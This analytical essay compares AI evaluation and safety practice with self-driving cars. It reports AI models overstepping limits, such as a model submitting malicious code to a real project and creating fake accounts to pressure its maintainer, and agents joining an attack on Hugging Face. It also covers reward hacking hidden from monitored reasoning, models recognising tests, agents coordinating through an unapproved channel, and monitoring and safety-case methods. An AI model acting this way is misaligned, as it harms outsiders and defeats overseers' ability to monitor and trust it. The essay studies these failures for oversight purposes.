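Like several driving benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful measure of progress. A model receives a description of a fault in a real program and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experts had reviewed every problem, and the industry used it widely. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

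OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

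Suppose that a programmer who had never seen the official fixes failed all 82 problems and solved everything else. The score would be

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The best models had already reached 80.9%. The ceiling is approximate, because some of the 82 problems may have been very hard rather than impossible, and the audit did not cover the problems that o3 solved reliably. But near such a ceiling, a higher score can easily come from memorization rather than skill.

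OpenAI found good evidence that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the official fix or exact details of it.

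Driving researchers had found much the same fault in nuScenes, where the turn command revealed part of the path the network had to predict. The planner without cameras could not have driven at all. The models that scored well on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, could certainly program, but their scores no longer measured how much better one was than another. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions.

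A sounder but more expensive test is to give models real work and have people judge the results. The research group Epoch AI did this with its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% on the grading criteria. It attributed the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness partly to developers training models for the benchmarks, and partly to benchmarks being built from tasks that are easy to grade.

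In November 2026, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that top Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Codevilla and colleagues had similarly found that a steering network with a very low prediction error could still drive disastrously. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so models may do better or worse at other kinds of work.

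### Reward hacking that goes unmentioned

Language models hack rewards, as learned driving systems have. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may write code that satisfies only those tests, much as some simulated cars drove around a stop line instead of waiting at the light. Developers of language models have an extra way to notice this, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and may mention the shortcut there. Developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks in training.

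Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in a small training run where this pressure fell on the written reasoning. The run was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
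| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is a count of words, so it looks much better than the change in behaviour. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer shown to the scorer, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to talk about hacking less, though it comes from one pair of small runs.

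The closest parallel in driving comes from robotaxi companies. When the press ranked them by their reported disengagements, a company could improve its position by telling supervisors to intervene less. In both cases, the penalty discouraged the warning sign without reducing the danger. A network that outputs only a steering angle gives no such warning, so engineers have to watch it drive to find its hacks. Language-model developers can still inspect the finished code, but that takes more effort than searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a hack.

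### Models that recognise a test

Language models can, in some sense, detect that they are being tested and perform better or worse as a result, which makes their test results much harder to interpret. No driving system is known to do this, though a driving network may steer differently in a simulator because simulated streets look different from real ones.

The best recent evidence comes from an accident during testing. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a series of hacking exercises in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.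 AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had stated that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a safe simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed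 "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

TransFuser, a driving system, offers a partial parallel. It mapped the road accurately in a scene where its planned path cut across the oncoming lane, so information in a network does not necessarily guide what the network does. Unlike TransFuser, which gave no reasons, Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons that all supported the same conclusion. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on, without better evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing the task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

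They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
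| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have zeros in the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be out of scope or harmful. That is more reassuring, although the model may also have recognised the test.

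Two kinds of suspicion can distort the rates, in opposite directions. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may overstate its real behaviour. A model that suspects a test of its alignment (whether it keeps to its makers' intentions and limits) may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the drop from 60% to zero reflects better alignment and how much reflects greater awareness of tests.

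An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model completes 100 exercises without an attack. If all 100 are good evidence about its behaviour in use, the highest attack rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about 3%. If the model suspected a test in 90 of them, only ten runs bear on how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit q comes from

(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05

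which gives q ≈ 26%. Testing it in thousands more exercises would help only if some of them were convincing enough to pass for real work.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, because a model can mistake a real setting for a test. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count an attack as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as a simulation.

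Evaluators estimate whether a model suspects it is being tested mostly from the same written reasoning that Google studied. The model under test produces that reasoning, and evaluators can't verify it independently. If developers penalised remarks about being tested, models might well make fewer of them while still recognising tests, and evaluators would then lose their main way of telling which results to trust.

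## Which safety practices have carried over to general-purpose models

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that driverless cars and language models both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation. She drew five lessons for regulators, some of which have held up better than others.

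### Five lessons from 2023

Cummings wrote that self-driving cars move human error from the driver to the people who write the software, rather than removing it. Uber's braking rule and Waymo's school-bus fault both fit this description. She also doubted that driverless cars would be safer than human drivers, and wrote that they had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. But Waymo's cars later had about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would have had.

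Her warning that AI failures are hard to predict has held up well. Nobody at Waymo seems to have expected a new prediction method to send cars past school buses. Her claim that these systems cannot cope with uncertainty was too strong for language models. She expected them to struggle with basic operations whenever the world did not match their training data, yet GPT-6 Astra did very well on a test in unfamiliar environments. But Mythos 5 misjudged its situation when it described a real software maintainer as simulated.

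Cummings also stressed maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Maintenance can also introduce faults, as Waymo's August 2025 update later did.

Her last lesson was about whole systems. In one incident, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and trapped another driver in a traffic jam. AI agents can also fail in groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

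Cummings wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits, instead of leaving companies to police themselves. Most of the safety practices that have carried over from driving to general-purpose models are still voluntary.

### Proposals for AI safety cases

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide the work of making a safety case into six steps:

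1. Describe the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and the setting in which it will run.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model developing a weapon of mass destruction.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
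6. Show the same for the parts acting together.

The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. A red team, playing the attackers, works out how someone could cause it and designs tasks that the model would first have to be able to do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on examples of how to do them. As models become more capable, fewer models will fail these tasks.

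A developer can argue instead that the model could do harm but reliably will not. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles to this argument that are familiar from driving: distribution shift, and dangerous situations too rare to appear in tests. Models that can detect when they are being tested are another obstacle. They also recommend that each approval cover a fixed period, and that auditors be able to revoke it when new evidence undermines the developer's case.

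Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The sketch requires the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to stay below one in ten million per year. By the method that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, demonstrating this from experience with 95% confidence would take

n ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million years

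of use without such an event. The evidence therefore has to come from tests, expert judgement and argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable models.

### The case Google DeepMind published

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has three steps:

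1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Judging by its results on test tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

A team of six led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing this argument, with little input from DeepMind, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers found the case much more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. Their main objection was to the first step. A software change can do serious damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent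 more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Ordinary checks had let both changes through.

Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure is well above it, with losses of about $2 billion in Britain alone, and one good counter-example is enough to cast doubt on the first step. If severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, a model that lacks it but is aware of its situation might still be dangerous, and DeepMind's tests would not rule this out.

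The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. The case does not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. To judge how rigorous the case should be, the reviewers used the car industry's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. They rated severity high, exposure possibly high and controllability uncertain. ISO 26262 would require its strictest level if all three ratings were at their maximum.

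Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI safety cases usually begin when development ends. The developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. For an AI model, such decisions include whether to limit what it learns about biological or nuclear weapons. Leveson had made much the same complaint about safety cases in older industries.

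AI models can also write safety cases, which adds a problem that Haddon-Cave did not have to consider. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case written by a model may look coherent even though nobody at the company understands it. They propose testing whether the person who approves a release can explain the safety case's argument, predict how the system will behave and revise the argument when challenged. They have designed these tests but not yet tried them.

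No developer appears to have published a safety case for everything a released model may do. Anthropic's risk reports are similar to safety cases. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research, then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The driving industry is not much more open, since Waymo has not published its full safety case either. The larger difference is that UN rules will require safety cases for driverless cars, while AI developers make them largely by choice.

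### Open-ended use and particular deployments

The main objection to borrowing safety practices from driving is that a general-purpose model has neither a clear operational design domain nor a good unit of exposure. Engineers can list the roads, speeds and weather that a car's domain includes, and miles are a tolerable measure of exposure because most miles in one city are similar. Buhl and colleagues expect that an AI safety case will often have to cover a widespread release in which many people use the model however they like. One conversation may be about a recipe and the next about a virus, so a million harmless conversations provide little evidence about the dangerous ones.

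Developers publish usage policies and restrict access to some models. These rules specify what people may do with a model, but they do not confine it to conditions where anyone has shown it to be safe. Similarly, Tesla's Autopilot manual listed restrictions that the software did not enforce.

The best reply is that particular deployments do have limits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues work through an example in which an invented company, whose robots share a workspace with people, wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Lee and colleagues describe a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Both uses have a defined task, known users and something that can be counted.

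Suppose that the robot company's engineers examine 3,000 of the agent's code changes and find no sabotage. If they would have recognised it, at most about one change in 1,000 contains any, at 95% confidence. An agent that makes 20,000 changes a year could therefore still have sabotaged 20 of them. The company would need many more checks, but it would at least know how many. (The numbers are invented.)

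This reply works for many workplace uses, with two reservations. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers do not give customers a safety case for the model itself, which customers could use to build their own. Lee and colleagues add that the developer may update the model without the customer's control, so the system in use may no longer be the one the customer tested.

It also leaves out the dangers that worry developers most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of their safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour. A customer's limited deployment does not cover a stranger who asks a public model for help with a weapon.

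### Holding back a release

Robotaxi companies expand in stages, and developers of AI models now have an equivalent in their safety frameworks. As Pistillo (2025) describes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, a company states in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without extra protection, and tests its models for them. If a model has the capabilities and the protection is inadequate, the company stops developing or releasing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions for halting in the policies it compared. Pistillo wants companies to also commit to a safety case at set points in development.

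In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercial release, but weaker evidence that the standard was high enough, since OpenAI set it.

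The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Waymo's published release process also lacks the first two, but Waymo needs permits from California, while an AI developer needs no such permit to release a model.

Staged release has carried over to the public launch of AI models, but it often starts too late. A half-trained car drives on a closed track or with a supervisor, whereas a new AI model may spend months before release doing real work inside the company that developed it. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. It adds that the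 attack on Hugging Face arose at a much earlier stage of development than the final version that outsiders usually test.

### Which humans to compare with

Waymo can compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. Developers often compare general-purpose models with people too, but usually to measure ability, as Epoch AI did with its staff's tasks. Hardly any of these comparisons measure how often people and models cause harm doing the same work.

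DeepMind's safety case shows why such a baseline is needed. Its first step assumed that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers found no case studies or data to support this assumption, only an analogy with past experience. Road safety researchers have police crash records, although they may dispute whether these miss a third of injury crashes. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often programmers sabotage code or advisers give dangerous advice.

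Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems have to pass a weaker test, which is to be no worse than the people or software they replace, even though nobody certified those either. The test can still be useful in a bounded deployment. For example, a government could have officials and the AI system assess the same tenders, then ask independent experts to count the serious errors each made. For a public chatbot, there is no obvious group of people doing the same job to compare it with.

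### Incidents without a denominator

Some developers now have to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), China's binding rules on incident reporting give companies there more baseline accountability on some measures than Western companies have.

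The public can't calculate an incident rate from any of this. If two companies each report 20 incidents, but one company's agents completed ten million tasks and the other's a billion, the first has a hundred times as many incidents per task. The same problem exists in driving but is milder, because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, though no other company does.

Tests such as the hacking exercises with Mythos 5 have a known number of runs, but their rates cannot be applied to ordinary work. Developers could use their logs to count agents' tasks, or the hours agents spend with internet access. It would make sense to measure agents' attacks on outsiders per task with internet access, and harmful advice per conversation on the subject in question. A single rate for all uses would hide differences between them, just as an average over all of Waymo's miles hides how its cars perform around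 school buses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The NTSB can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's consent. There is no equivalent agency for AI, but in autumn 2026 two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings. When METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

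In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies (which METR itself had disclosed) and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is correct, but it does not make METR's findings worthless. The NTSB could not force Tesla to adopt its recommendations either, and its reports still provide most of what outsiders know about the Tesla crashes it investigated. The important difference is that Tesla could not have ended the NTSB's investigations.

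Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly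 the limits on its work, which at least lets readers judge how much confidence to place in a finding of no problems.

Many researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet the chief executive's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

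Outside evaluation, unlike a crash investigation, can begin before anyone is hurt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would provide the adversarial scrutiny that internal reviewers, such as Waymo's, cannot fully replace.

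Outside scrutiny may soon become more common in the United States. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

### Recalling a model

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within hours, faster than Waymo can update a fleet. If it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also does not undo its work. In the robot company's case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point to the code the agent has already written for products that customers now have.

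The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. No US federal law creates a comparable power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

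A car recall filing can be useful even after the repair is complete, because the company has to explain the fault publicly, as Waymo did with the school buses. An AI developer that fixes a model usually has no such duty. Developers must report some incidents caused by faults, but those reports need not become public.

| Practice | In driving | Nearest form for AI models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
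| Safety case | Several companies write them, and the UN rules require them | Detailed proposals, risk reports and one published case about scheming | Partly |
| Stated domain of use | Roads, speeds and weather | Usage policies for public models; real limits in some particular deployments | Partly |
| Staged release | Supervised driving, then small areas, then expansion | Capability tests before launch, with some releases held back | Carried over for public launches, without permits |
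| Human baseline | Crash rates of human drivers on the same streets | Comparisons of ability, rarely of harm | Not carried over |
| Incident reports with exposure | Mandatory crash reports; mileage from Waymo only | Mandatory reports of some serious incidents, without a public count of use | Partly |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB, with legal authority | Outside evaluators, with access that the developer grants | Partly |
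| Power to order a recall | NHTSA | The European Commission; only bills in the US Congress | Partly, in the EU |
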